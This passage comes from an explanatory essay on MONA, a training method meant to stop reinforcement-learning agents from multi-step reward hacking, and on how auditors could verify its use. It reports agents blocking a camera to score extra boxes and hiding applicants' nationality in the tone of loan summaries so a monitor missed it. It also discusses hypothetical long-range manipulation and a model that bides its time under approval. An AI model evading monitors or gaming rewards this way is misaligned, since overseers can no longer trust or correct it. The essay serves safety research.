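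In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents scored about that in five runs. Ordinary agents scored higher. They had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. Swapping the nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but didn't change the MONA agents' scores.

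The third experiment used a four-by-four grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in just one. By first blocking the camera with one of the two boxes, it could eventually push in both. With accurate approval and an optimisation horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. Longer horizons made cheating more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons it still didn't cheat. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe. Developers can't rely on a longer horizon being safe, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a real cheat will take.

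Another experiment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents ended up bidding honestly, as they did under MONA.

The only published follow-up appears to be *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which covers just the grid. It replaced the ideal approval scores with scores from small models that had learned to predict intended and cheating behaviour.

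| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released, so they aren't an independent replication. The third comes from a run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath's result suggests that developers may struggle to build an overseer good enough to teach the task. It doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely do the task has few chances to cheat.

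### What a short optimisation horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant, so a program trained on human approval would probably not have learned it. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that amateur.

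In theory, a MONA agent can improve on its overseer to some extent. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Lindner argues that people can recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of, so an agent trained on their approval could become better than they are.

Commercial pressure favors longer horizons, because customers pay for agents that finish long jobs. A MONA agent will also almost always score lower on the reward its developer measures. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent scored lower but wrote better programs, and a developer without good separate tests would have seen only the lower score. A developer could also claim to use MONA while treating a whole afternoon's work as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate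 accurately. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

### How distant goals could get back in

An overseer's approval of a single step can depend on the overseer's own long-range plans. Filan raised with Lindner an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The agent is then rewarded for the first step of a long manipulation, even though training counts only the current step's reward.

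Lindner replies that a far-sighted manipulator might do well under MONA, but that training is unlikely to produce one because it rewards each preparatory step only if the step looks good to the overseer. Filan thinks the danger lies with overseers who can foresee a good result but not the bad way the agent will achieve it. Lindner considers such overseers rare, but agrees that a prediction market could behave like one.

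The loan experiment supports Ngo's concern in cases where approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model decide each loan from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though its optimisation horizon was still one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers judge whether an action seems useful without observing its consequences.

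A language model may also have distant goals before this training begins. It has learned from text by people who plan years ahead, and a developer may have given it a lasting character. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model might carry out multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Their best evidence against this worry comes from a grid agent that always cheated at the start but stopped under MONA. But that agent cheated openly in training and lost approval for it. Training would have nothing to correct in a model that earned full approval at every step while waiting for a later opportunity.

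### What an auditor could learn from training records

Behaviour alone may not show whether a developer used MONA. Suppose an overseer approves of the Saturday flight whenever Vienna carries a surcharge. The MONA agent will learn to switch flights when the surcharge changes, and a behavioural test will measure its decision horizon as six bookings or more. An agent trained on the total cost of finished trips could get the same result. An auditor could tell the two apart by checking what training rewarded, if the developer kept full records.

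| What the auditor wants to know | What to check |
|---|---|
| Did later rewards affect earlier actions? | Whether changing a later reward and recalculating alters the update for an earlier action |
| Did approval depend on outcomes? | When the overseer scored each action, and what they had seen by then |
| How long was a step? | The longest series of actions that shared one reward |
| Did anyone edit rewards afterwards? | The history of each recorded score |
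| Did distant outcomes matter anywhere else? | Earlier stages of training, and how the developer chose which version to release |

The first check has to include any network that predicts future rewards during training, because its predictions can pass later rewards back to earlier actions. The last check matters because choosing among trained agents can also favour far-sighted ones. If a developer trains ten agents with MONA and releases the one whose travellers were happiest in June, the developer has used a distant outcome to choose the agent, even though no training update used it.

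In one loan experiment at DeepMind, researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality, and the results looked much the same as before. Nobody could have worked out from the agent's behaviour which way the score ran, so records can matter more than results.

Farquhar and colleagues published randomly chosen transcripts from throughout training, along with the code for the grid experiment. They say they can't share some details of how they trained the language models. Outsiders can therefore read what those agents did but can't recalculate the training updates, though an auditor with confidential access could.

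Even complete records would show only what training rewarded, not which goals the model acquired. They could rule out one source of distant goals, but the model could still have picked up such goals from its original training text. A developer might also leave a training stage out of the records. An auditor could check for this by taking a saved version of the model, repeating a sample of the recorded updates, and comparing the result with the next saved version. The two would match only approximately, because running the computation on many chips in parallel introduces small random differences.
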